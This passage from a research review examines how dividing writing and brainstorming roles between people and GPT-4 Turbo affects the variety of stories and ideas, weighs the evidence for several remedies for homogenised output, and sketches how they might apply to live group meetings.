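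When people took any role except reviewing, the stories were more varied than those of all-AI chains, but in no role were they as varied as those of all-human chains. Reviewers could only comment, and GPT-4 Turbo controlled how their comments were used. Revisers worked last, so no model could smooth out their changes. They also contributed more, because two people revised each story but only one planned or drafted it.

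First drafts were about equally varied whether a person had planned them or written them from an AI plan. A difference in variety appeared as GPT-4 Turbo revised them. The model tended to keep a story's events and reword the text, so its revisions preserved a human plot better than human phrasing. People who revised a story were more likely to drop or transform parts of the plot.

Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best role for people, which they say adds variety while keeping the creativity of AI writing. The evidence that it keeps that creativity is weak. Stories planned by people did not differ significantly in creativity from either all-AI or all-human stories, and each condition had only about 24 chains. Average creativity was lowest for human revision (4.54) and highest for reviewing (5.33).

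The settings may also have made the all-AI chains unusually repetitive, since every request used a fairly low temperature and the same random seed. The stories became more varied when Li and colleagues raised the temperature and changed the seed each time, and also when they gave each copy of the model a different persona. Neither change made AI stories as varied as human ones, and both were tested only in all-AI chains, so the results don't show which role would suit people best in a chain that already has more variety.

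### From individuals to live groups

None of these remedies has been tested in a group of people who brainstorm together with AI at the same time.

| Remedy | Who took part | Compared with people without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Own ideas first | 60 people, each alone | No |
| Pooled models and varied prompts | Models only | Yes, with students' earlier ideas |
| Plots by ten personas | Writers, each alone | Yes |
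| Several personas in a chat | 20 people, each alone with the AI | No |
| Reward for originality | 600 people, each alone | Yes |
| Map of common answers | 16 people, who rated texts | No |
| A person at one stage of an AI chain | People who took turns | Yes |

Thinking alone first has the best evidence from live groups, but the groups Girotra and colleagues studied had no AI. It should still work fairly well with AI, because ideas people write down before consulting a model can't be copies of its suggestions. Groups could also easily combine solo work with pooling models. Each member could consult a different company's model before the meeting, so that they don't all arrive with the same suggestions. Once the meeting starts, however, everyone hears the same remarks, and the variety could shrink as it does in any interactive group.

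Rewarding originality is riskier in a group. Jo and Raghavan's participants competed against strangers whose work they never saw. Competition among colleagues could bring back the fear of being judged, which can sharply cut a person's output. A group might avoid this by rewarding the variety of its whole list, which would give members a reason to look for gaps rather than outdo one another.

Adding several AI personas to a group chat could make it harder to follow. Groups in the Koala study left most of a single agent's ideas undiscussed, and several agents would give people more to read. A group could instead use personas before the meeting to prepare a short list of ideas for each member.

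The writing chains suggest an order of work for a meeting: people settle on the needs or the plan, a model proposes ways to meet those needs or carry out the plan, and people make the last changes. Library staff might list reasons residents stay away, ask a model for several responses to each, and rewrite the ones they like. An experiment to test this would have to compare such groups with groups that use the model throughout and with nominal groups that have no AI.
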